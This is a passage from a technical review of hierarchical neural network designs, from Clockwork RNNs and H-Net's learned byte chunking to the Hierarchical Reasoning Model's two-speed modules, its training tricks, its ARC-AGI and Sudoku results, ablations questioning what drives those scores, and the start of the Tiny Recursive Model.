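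*A Clockwork RNN* (Koutník, Greff and colleagues, 2014) describes a recurrent network whose hidden state is divided into modules, each with a fixed period. A module updates only when the step number is divisible by its period. It can read its own state and those of slower modules, but not those of faster ones. With periods of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the first three modules update at step 12, and the fourth keeps its previous state.

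| Module | Period | At step 12 | Modules it can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | updates | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 2 | updates | 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 4 | updates | 3, 4 |
| 4 | 8 | keeps its state from step 8 | 4 |

The slow modules thus provide context for the fast ones, as a plan would. But module 4 takes in new input only at steps 8, 16, 24 and so on, and receives no information from the faster modules about the steps in between, so its lasting state depends on only one input in eight.

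Koutník and colleagues compared this design with a plain recurrent network and an LSTM, a recurrent network whose learned gates control what it stores and forgets. All three had about the same number of parameters. On recordings of 25 spoken words, the largest clockwork network had an error rate of 16.8%, compared with 34.2% for the LSTM and 66.8% for the plain network. The data set was tiny, with 125 recordings for training and 50 for testing. The clockwork network also did best at reproducing snippets of music, with an average error less than a fifth of the LSTM's.

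Fixed periods suit sound better than text because words vary in length, so a clock that ticks every eight letters soon stops lining up with them. Chung, Ahn and Bengio (2016), in *Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a clockwork network and an LSTM on newspaper text. The clockwork network scored 1.40 bits per character and the LSTM scored 1.29. Bits per character is the average number of bits needed to encode the next character given the model's predictions, so lower is better.

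*Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) reports a similar weakness on a simulated task with a remote-controlled robot. The network had to track hidden facts that changed at irregular times. A clockwork network with periods of 1, 4 and 8 predicted well on data like its training set but poorly once the usual pattern of actions changed. Other recurrent networks had the same problem to a lesser degree.

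Koutník and colleagues considered learning the periods, but the rule "update if the step number is divisible by the period" gives no gradient. *Gated Feedback Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) avoids fixed periods by stacking layers, connecting them all to one another and learning gates that control the connections.

### Learned boundaries and yes-or-no decisions

Chung and colleagues replaced the clock with a boundary detector in each layer except the top one. At every step, the detector outputs 1 if a segment has just ended and 0 otherwise. These outputs determine which of three operations a layer performs:

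- It copies its state unchanged if the layer below is still in the middle of a segment.
- It updates its state if the layer below has just finished one, and takes in that segment's summary.
- It flushes its state if it finished a segment of its own at the previous step. The layer above has already received the summary, so this layer erases its state and starts again with context from above.

Suppose the first detector has learned to fire at spaces. While the first layer reads the letters of "flight", the second layer copies its previous state unchanged. The second layer takes in a summary of the word at the space that follows, and the first layer flushes at the next letter. The method doesn't limit the number of boundaries, but each one has a drawback, because flushing erases what the layer had accumulated.

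Such a detector is hard to train because its output jumps from 0 to 1. It computes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds 0.5. Moving the number from 0.30 to 0.31 doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show whether a boundary there would have been better. Chung and colleagues used a workaround called the straight-through estimator. The network makes the hard decision when it runs, but training computes the gradient as if the output had risen gradually along a ramp. This gradient is systematically wrong, though often good enough. Steepening the ramp during training brings the ramp closer to the real decision, and this improved the score on newspaper text from 1.25 to 1.24. Chung and colleagues didn't steepen the ramp on larger data sets, where they had trouble finding a good schedule.

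The network did better than the researchers' LSTM, which scored 1.29, and needed fewer updates. On a sample of 270 characters, its three layers updated 270, 56 and 9 times, for a total of 335. An ordinary three-layer network would have made 810 updates. Many of the network's boundaries fell at spaces, and one split "telephone" into "tele" and "phone".

*Revisiting the Hierarchical Multiscale LSTM* (Kádár, Côté and colleagues, 2018), a replication that worked from the original code, casts doubt on what the boundaries contribute. On Wikipedia text, its multiscale network scored 1.36, not the published 1.29, and an ordinary LSTM scored 1.37. On newspaper text, a simpler output layer improved both models, to 1.25 for the multiscale network and 1.26 for the LSTM.

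Kádár and colleagues couldn't reproduce the word-like segments either. In one version, the first detector fired nearly five times as often as the second, as one would expect of words and phrases. After a small change to the ramp's slope, it fired only one and a half times as often, yet the score stayed at 1.27. Removing the connection from slower layers to faster ones worsened the score only slightly, from 1.27 to 1.28. If the slow layers had held a plan that the fast layers needed, the score should have worsened more. The test isn't conclusive, because the output layer could still read the slow states directly.

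### Patches in transformers

Transformers don't need slow states as much for memory, since attention can read a distant position directly, but they do need a lot of computation. Most language models read tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which hides spelling and handles some languages badly. A model that reads bytes (roughly one per letter in English) avoids this, but it has to process a sequence four or five times as long. A slower level can reduce the computation by running the compute-heavy layers once per group of bytes.

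The first designs used fixed-size groups. The Hourglass model, introduced in *Hierarchical Transformers Are More Efficient Language Models* (2021), shortens the sequence inside the network and predicts text better than an ordinary transformer that uses the same amount of computation.

*MEGABYTE* (Yu, Simig and colleagues, 2023) cuts the input into groups of bytes called patches. A large global model reads the earlier patches and produces a vector for the next one, and a small local model then writes that patch byte by byte. The local model is necessary because a patch may have several plausible contents. If "cat" and "dog" are equally likely, a model that predicts each letter independently can produce "cag" or "dot". The local model predicts each letter from the ones already written, so after "c" it can continue with "at".

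Most letters within a word are easy to predict, so a small model can handle them. A MegaByte model with 1.5 billion parameters generated text 40% faster than an ordinary transformer with 350 million. But predictions got worse towards the end of each patch, which Yu and colleagues attribute to a growing reliance on the weaker local model. The global model's influence seems to weaken within a few bytes.

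Fixed patches have the clockwork network's weakness, because the same word can fall into different patches each time it appears. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, start a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict. A small separate language model estimates the probability of every possible next byte, and the system computes the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

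which is high when many bytes are plausible. If *H* exceeds a threshold, a new patch begins. In "George R.R. Martin", the "G" is hard to predict and so is the "e" after it. Everything after that is easy, so the "G" becomes a patch of its own and the rest of the name forms another.

Schmidhuber had already proposed using entropy as a measure of a network's confidence. But his higher level reacts after a surprise, whereas the Byte Latent Transformer runs its large model before a byte that is likely to be surprising. Pagnoni and colleagues trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to 4 trillion bytes. The models matched Llama 3, a token-based model, when trained with the same amount of computation. Longer patches could cut the computation needed to run the models by up to half, with a small loss of accuracy.

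### How H-Net learns its chunks

The Byte Latent Transformer's boundaries come from a separate model, so training the main network can't improve them. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, by Hwang, Wang and Gu, introduced H-Net, which learns the boundaries together with the rest of the network. Its encoder produces a state for each byte, and the boundary probability follows the rule already given for action sequences, *p* = (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the cosine similarity between projections of neighbouring states. The threshold is 0.5, so a cosine of 0.2 (*p* = 0.4) continues the chunk and a cosine of −0.4 (*p* = 0.7) starts a new one. The main network receives only the encoder states at the boundaries.

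This is another yes-or-no decision, and H-Net deals with it partly by smoothing. After the main network has produced a vector **z**ⱼ for each chunk, the decoder receives a blend:

**s**ⱼ = *P*ⱼ **z**ⱼ + (1 − *P*ⱼ) **s**ⱼ₋₁,

where *P*ⱼ is the probability of the boundary that opened chunk *j*. With *P* = 0.7, the decoder gets 70% of the new vector and 30% of the previous blend. A small change in *P* now changes the output slightly, so the gradient shows whether a more or less confident boundary would have helped. H-Net also uses the straight-through estimator. Without smoothing, the number of chunks fluctuated wildly during training and predictions became much worse.

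Left to itself, the network could make every byte a chunk, which saves nothing, or merge so many that it loses information. The ratio loss discourages both. For a target of one chunk per *N* bytes, it is

*N*/(*N* − 1) × [(*N* − 1)*FG* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *G*)],

where *F* is the share of bytes that start a chunk and *G* is the average boundary probability. With *N* = 6, the loss is 1 if *F* and *G* are both one sixth. It rises to 6 if every byte starts a chunk and to 1.2 if none does. *F* counts hard decisions and has no gradient, so training adjusts *G*, and *F* tends to follow. The loss has a small weight and doesn't impose the target strictly: with *N* = 6, chunks averaged 4.8 bytes.

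### Learned chunks against simpler rules

Hwang and colleagues trained byte models on the same English text as ordinary token models with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, using the same computation per byte. Accuracy is the average over seven standard tests, and fewer bits per byte means better prediction.

| Model | Bits per byte (smaller size) | Accuracy | Bits per byte (larger size) | Accuracy |
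|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-based transformer | 0.756 | 53.3% | 0.730 | 55.5% |
| H-Net, fixed groups of six bytes | 0.780 | 51.6% | not trained | not trained |
| H-Net, new chunk at spaces | 0.755 | 53.4% | 0.726 | 57.1% |
| H-Net, learned chunks | 0.755 | 53.6% | 0.728 | 56.2% |
| H-Net, learned chunks on two levels | 0.743 | 55.5% | 0.715 | 58.2% |

Fixed groups do worst, so letting the boundaries depend on the text clearly helps. But one level of learned boundaries, which mostly fall at spaces, does no better on English than the rule based on spaces, and does slightly worse at the larger size.

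The second level improves accuracy. At the smaller size, the two-level model is about as accurate as the larger token model. Extra parameters don't explain this gain. The model with boundaries at spaces has nearly as many, and a byte model without chunks but with a similar number, only some of them active at each step, did far worse with the same amount of computation.

The two-level model also did better where spaces are a poor guide to boundaries. On a Chinese test of working out what a pronoun refers to, it scored 66.3%, compared with 62.9% for H-Net with the rule about spaces and 59.9% for the token model. The two H-Nets differ in the number of levels as well as the boundary rule, so learned boundaries may not explain the whole gain. On program code, the two versions of H-Net were practically tied, at 0.3161 and 0.3163 bits per byte, and both did better than the token model, at 0.3376.

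These savings are in theoretical computation. Hwang and colleagues estimate that training with their current code may take up to twice as long as training an ordinary model, and they tested models only up to the computation of a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer.

Work in 2026 has focused on where the boundaries between segments fall. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) lets the compression target vary. In its examples, a fixed target splits "checking" into "ch" and "ecking" and cuts "model" into three pieces, while the adaptive version keeps both words whole. Whole words look better to a reader, but Kádár and colleagues' results are a reason not to treat them as evidence of better predictions.

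*SOMBRERO* (2026) measures how hard the bytes at the boundaries are to predict, which is more relevant. It also explains that when a boundary falls at a space, the model predicts the space itself from the previous chunk. The new chunk's extra computation goes into predicting the first letter of the next word, which is usually the hardest to predict.

### A chunk is not a subgoal

The encoder state that opens a chunk only summarises what the model has read. *Zonkey* (2026), which describes a rival design, notes that H-Net takes its boundaries from "a sequence that already exists".

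The main network's output is a better candidate for a plan. Suppose H-Net is writing "She booked the flight" and has reached the space after "the". The main network produces its output before the decoder writes any letters of "flight", and the decoder keeps using that output until the next boundary. The output therefore forms early and persists over several steps, which are the first two of the four conditions for a plan. Because the decoder uses the output, changing it would probably change the letters.

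But an ordinary token model does much the same, since its last hidden state also forms before the next token and determines several letters at once. A model can predict the word "flight" without having a goal that the word serves. Training rewards H-Net only for predicting the next byte. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) modifies a similar network to predict several bytes at once, but this extends its predictions by letters rather than sentences.

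Chunks and subgoals also end for different reasons. The Lisbon agent's subgoal "find a flight" ends when the agent has secured a seat. An H-Net chunk ends when one encoder state differs enough from the previous one. Applied to the agent's clicks, this rule might start a new chunk whenever the agent opens a new website, even though it is still looking for a flight.

The skills in *Hierarchical Latent Action Model* raise this problem. A separate trained model first infers the actions, and chunking then divides them into stretches. Each stretch describes what someone did. It becomes a subgoal only if a higher level selects it before the actions occur and they then follow it.

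More levels wouldn't remove the difference. H-Net's second level groups words into units like "the backbone" and "such as". Hwang and colleagues expect further levels to form clauses and sentences, though they haven't trained a third level. With longer chunks, each output of the main network would guide more text, but each chunk would still begin with a summary of the text before it.

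## How the 2025 Hierarchical Reasoning Model works

Wang and colleagues published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model in June 2025. Like H-Net, it has a slow level and a fast level. H-Net's slow level moves through a text one chunk at a time, but both levels of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model work on the whole input from the start. Their schedule is based on rounds of computation rather than positions in a text.

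The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a puzzle-solving network with about 27 million parameters. It starts from random weights and trains on one kind of puzzle at a time. For Sudoku, its "tokens" are digits and blanks, and it fills in all 81 cells at once rather than one after another. It can't read an instruction or write a sentence. As Jolicoeur-Martineau notes, it gives a single fixed answer to each input, so it doesn't suit questions with many good answers. People often call it a language model, which is an easy mistake to make because Wang and colleagues compare it with language models, and because a later system, Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B*, is a language model with the same architecture.

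### Two states for one grid

The model has four parts: an input network, a low-level module L, a high-level module H and an output network. On a Sudoku, the input network turns each cell into a vector of 512 numbers. L and H each keep a state of the same shape, with one vector per cell. The two modules have separate weights but the same design, with four transformer layers in which every cell can attend to every other cell.

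At step *i*, the states change as follows:

z_L(*i*) = f_L( z_L(*i* − 1), z_H(*i* − 1), x )

z_H(*i*) = f_H( z_H(*i* − 1), z_L(*i*) ) if *i* is a multiple of *T*; otherwise z_H(*i*) = z_H(*i* − 1)

Here x is the embedded puzzle, f_L and f_H are the two modules, and *T* is the number of L updates for each H update.

L, the fast module, receives its own previous state, H's state and the puzzle. H, the slow module, receives its own previous state and the state L has just reached, but not the puzzle, so the given digits can reach H only through L. This differs from the clockwork network, where slow modules received no input from faster ones. The output network receives only H's state.

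Each module adds its inputs together. For every cell, L receives a single vector that is the sum of three others, so H can influence L only by changing that sum.

Some later papers give a slightly different second equation. In *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Es'kin and Smorkalov, 2026), H reads L's state from one step earlier, as it did in the first version of the original paper. In the latest version of the original paper, H reads L's newest state, and Jolicoeur-Martineau describes the procedure the same way.

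### Counting the depth

In the benchmark experiments, H updates twice per segment, and L updates twice before each H update. One segment looks like this:

| Update | Module | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | L's state, H's state, the puzzle |
| 2 | L | L's state, H's state, the puzzle |
| 3 | H | H's state, L's state |
| 4 | L | L's state, H's new state, the puzzle |
| 5 | L | L's state, H's new state, the puzzle |
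| 6 | H | H's state, L's state |

The output network then turns H's state into a filled-in grid. If the model continues, the next segment starts from the two modules' final states. Over the full 16 segments, the modules run a total of 6 × 16 = 96 times. Each module has four layers, so the effective depth is 96 × 4 = 384 layers, although the network contains only eight distinct layers.

### Settling and starting again

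Wang and colleagues use "hierarchical convergence" to address the problem of recurrent networks settling too early. After L settles, H changes the context L works in, and L's state starts changing again.

For example, suppose L is a single number that starts at 0, and each update moves it halfway to a resting value that depends on H. If the resting value is 8, L goes to 4 and then to 6. If H stays the same, the next two values are 7 and 7.5, and the moves shrink from 4 at the first step to 0.5 at the fourth. If H instead updates after the second step and raises the resting value to 12, the next two values are 9 and 10.5, and the fourth move is 1.5 instead of 0.5.

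In the equation, L continues from its last state and only the value it converges toward changes, although Wang and colleagues describe this as resetting L.

To test this, Wang and colleagues measured how much each state changed from one step to the next. H's changes shrank steadily. L's changes shrank within each cycle and jumped again after each H update, while those in a plain recurrent network soon approached zero. This supports the claim that H keeps L active. Wang and colleagues also say that H "directs the overall problem-solving strategy", but the measurement can't establish this, because any sufficiently large change in H would make L change again.

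### A gradient from the last two updates

Researchers usually train a recurrent network by storing every intermediate state and working backwards through all of them. This method, backpropagation through time, needs more memory for every added step. Wang and colleagues work backwards through only the last L update and the last H update (numbers 5 and 6 in the table) and treat everything earlier as fixed. The gradient therefore passes through eight of the 24 layer applications in a segment, and memory use stays the same however many updates come before.

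Their justification assumes that the states reach a fixed point, where a further update would change nothing. Let *F* stand for a full cycle in which L settles and H then updates once. At a fixed point z\*, *F*(z\*) = z\*. A result called the implicit function theorem then gives the effect of the weights θ on z\* without retracing the path that led there:

∂z\*/∂θ = (*I* − *J*)⁻¹ ∂*F*/∂θ

*I* is the identity matrix. *J* shows how a small change in H's state before a cycle would change its state afterwards. Inverting such a large matrix takes a lot of computation, but if *J* makes disturbances die out, the inverse equals an infinite sum, the Neumann series:

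(*I* − *J*)⁻¹ = *I* + *J* + *J*² + *J*³ + …

Each term adds the influence of one more earlier cycle. The one-step gradient keeps only the first term, *I*. Wang and colleagues also use this shortcut for the steps L takes as it settles.

An example in which the state is a single number shows how much the shortcut leaves out. Let *F*(z) = 0.5z + θ. The fixed point is z\* = 2θ, so the true gradient is 2, which is also the sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + .... The one-step gradient keeps only the first term, 1, so it has the right sign but half the size. If the 0.5 were 0.9, the true gradient would be 10 and the one-step gradient would still be 1. When the state consists of thousands of numbers, the missing terms can change the gradient's direction as well as its size.

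The approximation is most accurate when earlier cycles have little lasting influence. Jolicoeur-Martineau doubts that so few updates bring the states close enough to a fixed point to justify the approximation.

### Feedback after every segment

The one-step gradient covers only the end of one segment. Deep supervision trains the model to use many segments by computing a loss and updating the weights after each one. The first segment starts from random states, which the researchers draw once and reuse for every puzzle.

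Each later segment receives the previous states as plain numbers, so its gradient can't reach back into earlier segments. This saves computation as well as memory. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) explains that if each segment's loss were backpropagated through all the earlier segments, the total computation would grow with the square of the number of segments. For 16 segments, the backward pass would cover 1 + 2 + … + 16 = 136 segments, instead of at most 16 with the states cut off.

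Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) point out in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that this closely resembles training a diffusion model. But here the unfinished states come from the network's own earlier computation instead of added noise.

The training target after every segment, including the first, is the complete solution. Since the output network reads only H, training pushes H towards a state that decodes into a full grid. The loss does not reward intermediate aims such as "finish the top-left box first". Such an aim could still develop in either state if it helped the model reach the solution, but the training procedure does not require one.

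### Learning when to stop

Some puzzles need fewer segments than others, so the model also learns when to stop. A small additional output layer computes two numbers between 0 and 1 from H's final state, Q_halt and Q_continue, which estimate the eventual reward for stopping and for continuing. Wang and colleagues train these estimates with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method.

Stopping earns a reward of 1 if every cell is correct and 0 otherwise. Going on earns nothing immediately but leaves the chance of a reward later. The training targets are:

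- for Q_halt, 1 if the current grid is entirely correct and 0 if it isn't;
- for Q_continue, the larger of the next segment's Q_halt and Q_continue, or just the next Q_halt once the model has reached the maximum number of segments.

Suppose the grid still has two wrong cells after segment 3, and segment 4 gives Q_halt = 0.7 and Q_continue = 0.6. For segment 3, the target for Q_halt is 0 and the target for Q_continue is 0.7, so the model learns to continue from states like this one. The total loss adds the error in these two estimates to the error in the grid.

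During training, the model stops when Q_halt exceeds Q_continue or when it reaches the maximum number of segments. The training program occasionally sets a random minimum of two or more segments so that the model also trains on long runs.

Q-learning with neural networks is often unstable, so researchers usually add extra mechanisms to stabilise it. Wang and colleagues omit these, arguing that their optimiser and normalisation layers keep training stable by bounding the weights.

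Stopping early saves a lot of training time, because the model spends fewer than two segments on an average Sudoku and a new puzzle replaces each finished one. But according to Jolicoeur-Martineau, computing the target for Q_continue offsets part of this saving. The target depends on the next segment, so the program has to run that segment too, which means two forward passes for every weight update.

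The released code doesn't use the learned stopping rule during testing, and Ge and colleagues found that it almost always runs the maximum number of segments. They modified the code to stop when the model's estimates favoured stopping. Some hard Sudokus were already correct after a handful of segments, but running to the maximum still gave the best accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained with a limit of eight segments solved more Sudokus when allowed 16. Extra segments made little difference on ARC-AGI, which they attribute to its solutions needing only a few transformations.

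### Sudokus, mazes and ARC-AGI

Wang and colleagues built *Sudoku-Extreme* because the usual collections were too easy. They combined about 1.1 million easier puzzles with 3.1 million that Sudoku enthusiasts consider exceptionally hard, and set aside a tenth for testing. A strong conventional solver has to guess and backtrack an average of 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 times for a recent handmade collection. The main experiment uses only 1,000 of the training puzzles. An answer counts as correct only if the whole grid is right.

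*Maze-Hard* consists of 30 × 30 mazes whose shortest route is longer than 110 steps. The dataset has 1,000 mazes for training and 1,000 for testing. The model has to mark a shortest route, so a valid but longer route counts as wrong.

ARC-AGI tests whether a system can infer a rule from examples. A task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, where applying an unstated rule to the first grid in each pair produces the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with blue. The solver then gets a new input grid and has two attempts to produce the output. ARC-AGI-2 uses harder rules than ARC-AGI-1, often several at once.

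Jolicoeur-Martineau collected the results below from the original paper. The second row shows a transformer that has as many parameters as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and that Wang and colleagues trained on the same puzzles.

| System | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Transformer of the same size | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
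| o3-mini-high (OpenAI) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.8% | 1.3% |

Wang and colleagues also report near-perfect accuracy on Sudoku, but they trained that model on the full set of 3,831,994 puzzles. Even in the main experiment, the model trained on more than the 1,000 original puzzles. The researchers created additional ones by swapping digits and moving bands of three rows, which changes a Sudoku's appearance but not its logic. They didn't do this for mazes.

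The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's lead over language models on ARC-AGI-1 was short-lived. A few months later, Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison included Grok 4, a language model from xAI, at 66.7%. ARC Prize tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on hidden tasks, where it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. Part of the drop on ARC-AGI-1 may be due to a difference in difficulty, since nobody has calibrated the public and hidden sets against each other.

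### Identifiers, variants and votes

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model never receives an ARC-AGI task's example pairs and new grid together, whereas a person would work out the rule from the examples and then apply it to the new grid. ARC Prize explains that the program splits every task into separate input-output pairs and labels each with a puzzle identifier. The model receives the input grid along with a learned vector for that identifier.

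Suppose the task about enclosed areas has identifier 731. During training, the model gets the first grid of each example pair together with 731 and learns to produce the second. At test time, it gets the new grid and 731, which is its only indication of which rule to apply.

The model learns a vector for each task's identifier during training, so the training data must include the example pairs from the test tasks. The training set for ARC-AGI-1 contained 960 tasks: 400 from the official training set, 160 from a related collection called ConceptARC, and the 400 evaluation tasks. The test outputs stay hidden, and ARC-AGI provides the example pairs for solvers to use, so this doesn't leak the answers. But the model can't attempt an unfamiliar task without further training, because it has no vector for the new identifier. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that the model's successor,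 the Tiny Recursive Model, depends just as strictly on the correct identifier.

On ARC-AGI, training stores what the model has learned about a task's rule in the vector for the task's identifier and in the network's weights, so the slow module doesn't work out the rule from examples while solving the task. The slow module's state might still hold a plan for applying the rule, but a high score isn't evidence that the model forms a strategy for a task it wasn't trained on.

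The reported score also depends on a vote. The program makes 1,000 variants of each test input by rotating, flipping or shifting the grid and exchanging colours, and gives each variant its own identifier. The model answers each variant, and the program reverses the changes in the answers. The two most common answers become the two attempts. For the Tiny Recursive Model, *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* found that this kind of vote added 10.75 percentage points to first-attempt accuracy, compared with a single pass on the original grid. The Sudoku and maze scores come from a single run without a vote.

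### A comparison with mouse cortex

Wang and colleagues based the two-speed design on the cortex, whose higher areas tend to integrate information over longer periods than lower ones. They looked for a resemblance between the trained model and the brain using a measure called the participation ratio, but they don't claim that their modules correspond to particular brain rhythms.

The participation ratio estimates how many independent directions a set of states spreads over. It is

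PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where each λᵢ is the variance of the states along one direction (formally, an eigenvalue of their covariance matrix). If the states vary equally along four directions, with a variance of 1 in each, the ratio is 16/4 = 4. If the variances are 9, 1, 1 and 1, it is 144/84, or about 1.7, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

In mice, areas higher in the cortical hierarchy tend to have higher ratios. Wang and colleagues recorded both modules' states on 100 Sudokus, before and after training:

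| Module | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| H | 40.75 | 89.95 |
| L | 42.09 | 30.22 |

The difference between the modules comes from training, not from the architecture alone. After training, H's ratio is about 2.98 times L's, compared with a corresponding figure of about 2.25 in mouse cortex. H's ratio also rose as the researchers increased the number of Sudokus from 10 to 100, while L's stayed about the same. They suggest that the model has learned an organising principle that the brain also uses.

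This evidence is correlational, as *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* acknowledges, so it doesn't show that the model needs a high-dimensional slow state to solve puzzles. The paper says that forcing the dimension down to test this could disrupt training in other ways.

A simpler possible explanation for the numbers is that H may hold only draft solutions. The output network takes only H as input, so H has to differ enough between puzzles to produce 100 different solutions. Draft solutions alone might therefore spread H over many directions, and over more of them as the number of puzzles grew. The participation ratio measures how varied the states are, so it can't distinguish varied plans from varied answers.

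### What the main baseline leaves open

The paper's main test of the architecture was a comparison with the transformer in its results table, which scored 19 points less than the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on ARC-AGI-1. The transformer passes its input once through a single stack of eight layers. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has two modules at different speeds, carries its states through as many as 96 module updates, and learns when to stop during training. Any of these differences, or a combination of them, could account for the gap. Wang and colleagues credit the improvement to the hierarchical framework and the halting method together.

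In further tests with the full Sudoku training set, the eight-layer transformer solved 16.9% of the puzzles. Making a transformer wider didn't help, and making it deeper helped only up to a point. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model kept improving to near-perfect accuracy. This is good evidence that hard Sudokus need many steps in sequence and that the model can use them. It is weaker evidence for a slow planner, because a single-speed network might do as well with the same steps and feedback. Ge and colleagues, like ARC Prize, later replaced the two modules and found that the two-speed design contributed little.

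## What drives the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's puzzle scores

Since Wang and colleagues published their results, other researchers have separately varied the model's two speeds, its repeated segments and its training data. On ARC-AGI, most of the score comes from repeated feedback during training and from training on the test tasks' own examples. The two-speed split adds a few points at most. On Sudoku, a slowly changing state helps, apparently because it keeps the network from memorising its training puzzles.

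### Repeated rounds against two speeds

ARC Prize ran the released program on ARC-AGI-1, changing one part at a time. In one test, it replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, about 27 million parameters, but kept the repeated segments and the loss after each. Other tests limited the number of segments or removed part of the training data.

| Change | Score with the change | Score without it |
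|---|---|---|
| One segment instead of many | 19% | 39% |
| An ordinary transformer instead of the two modules | 35.7% | 39.0% |
| Training only on the evaluation tasks' examples | 31% | 41% |

Jolicoeur-Martineau gives the figures in the first two rows. ARC Prize itself puts the transformer within about five points of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. All these scores are for public tasks. ARC Prize doesn't think the model had overfitted to them, because it scored 32% on hidden tasks, where an overfitted model's score could have fallen to about 10% or less.

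With a single segment, the transformer and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model did equally well. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model pulled ahead with more segments, but the gap narrowed as the number grew further. The comparison favoured the Hierarchical Reasoning Model because that model used more computation and nobody tuned the transformer's training settings. The two modules' contribution may therefore be even smaller than the gap in the table.

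The number of segments mattered much more. Going from one segment to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from training with more segments, which improved what the network could do in a single pass. A model trained with up to 16 segments but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one. Using the learned stopping rule instead of always running 16 segments changed the score by only a few points.

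Ge and colleagues tested the two modules more directly by removing the slow module and doubling the fast one to eight layers, so that a single network updated a single state. This network's learning curve matched or slightly exceeded the original's, and training took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes on the same type of processor. Wang and colleagues' eight-layer transformer, which did not use repeated rounds, had scored only 21.0% on ARC-AGI-1, close to the 19% that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored with one segment.

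### Reused layers or more computation

Repeating a network's layers adds computation, but it also means that every stage uses the same layers. In *Universal Reasoning Model*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated these effects by giving looped and ordinary transformers the same amount of computation. On ARC-AGI-1, a transformer that applied four layers eight times solved 40.0% of tasks on the first attempt, compared with 23.75% for a transformer with 32 different layers and eight times as many parameters.

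Reusing layers therefore seems to help in itself, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Another ordinary transformer, with 16 wider layers and the same amount of computation, scored 0%, probably because of a failure in training rather than a limit on what the network can compute. The 32-layer network may have had a milder form of the same problem.

The full Universal Reasoning Model, which has one state and one speed, scored 53.8%, compared with 34.4% for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model in Gao and colleagues' own runs. Much of its lead comes from a short convolution, an operation that mixes each position's numbers with those of its neighbour. Without the convolution, the score fell to 45.3%. That 8.5-point drop is larger than the gain from the whole two-speed design in ARC Prize's test. Rodrigues and Kang also found that single-state recurrent transformers performed comparably to the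 Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

### What the training data contribute

The model keeps three quarters of its ARC-AGI-1 score when it trains only on the examples from the evaluation tasks. It therefore learns most of what it needs from those examples rather than from other tasks. ARC Prize compares this training to writing a small program for each task and storing it in the network's weights. A stricter test would train a separate model for each task. ARC Prize didn't have time to run this test, but guessed that the score would be about 21%, the result of an earlier method by Liao and Gu that trains this way.

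In *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) counted 27.3 million parameters in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's network and 448.7 million in its table of puzzle identifier vectors. Every rotated or recoloured variant of a task gets its own vector of 512 numbers, so the table has about 876,000 vectors. The model's usual parameter count of 27 million excludes this table.

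*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* reports that the Tiny Recursive Model scored 40% with the correct identifier and zero with a blank or random one. A person who saw only the new grid, without the examples, would also fail.

Wang and colleagues told ARC Prize that they had also tried giving the model a task's examples alongside the new grid. They said this worked well on larger collections of ARC-like tasks, but identifiers did much better on ARC-AGI itself, which has few tasks. ARC Prize didn't repeat these comparisons. If the results hold up, the identifiers are a way to handle scarce data, and the architecture could work without them.

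Variants of each task also raise the score. The original program makes up to 1,000 per task, but ARC Prize got nearly the full score with 300 and came within 4% of it with 30. Variants helped more during training than in the final vote, although the vote added nearly 11 points to the Tiny Recursive Model's score.

Maze accuracy can depend heavily on a detail of data preparation. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, point out that a maze can have several equally short routes, and that the program behind the dataset always picks among them by the same rule. Rotating a maze together with its marked route can break that rule, so the model trains on routes that the test would count as wrong. Training with such rotated copies cut the Tiny Recursive Model's accuracy from 84.6% to 11.7%. Recomputing the routes for the rotated mazes raised it to 94.5%, about ten points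 higher than training without rotated copies. That gain is nearly as large as the published gap between the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model on mazes.

### One small network, an answer and some notes

Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model keeps the repeated rounds and simplifies almost everything else. It has one network with two layers. It still carries two states, but Jolicoeur-Martineau treats them as the current answer, *y*, and working notes, *z*. One cycle looks like this:

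1. The network updates the notes six times, each time from the puzzle, the answer and the previous notes: *z* ← f(*x* + *y* + *z*).
2. The same network updates the answer once, from the answer and the notes: *y* ← f(*y* + *z*).

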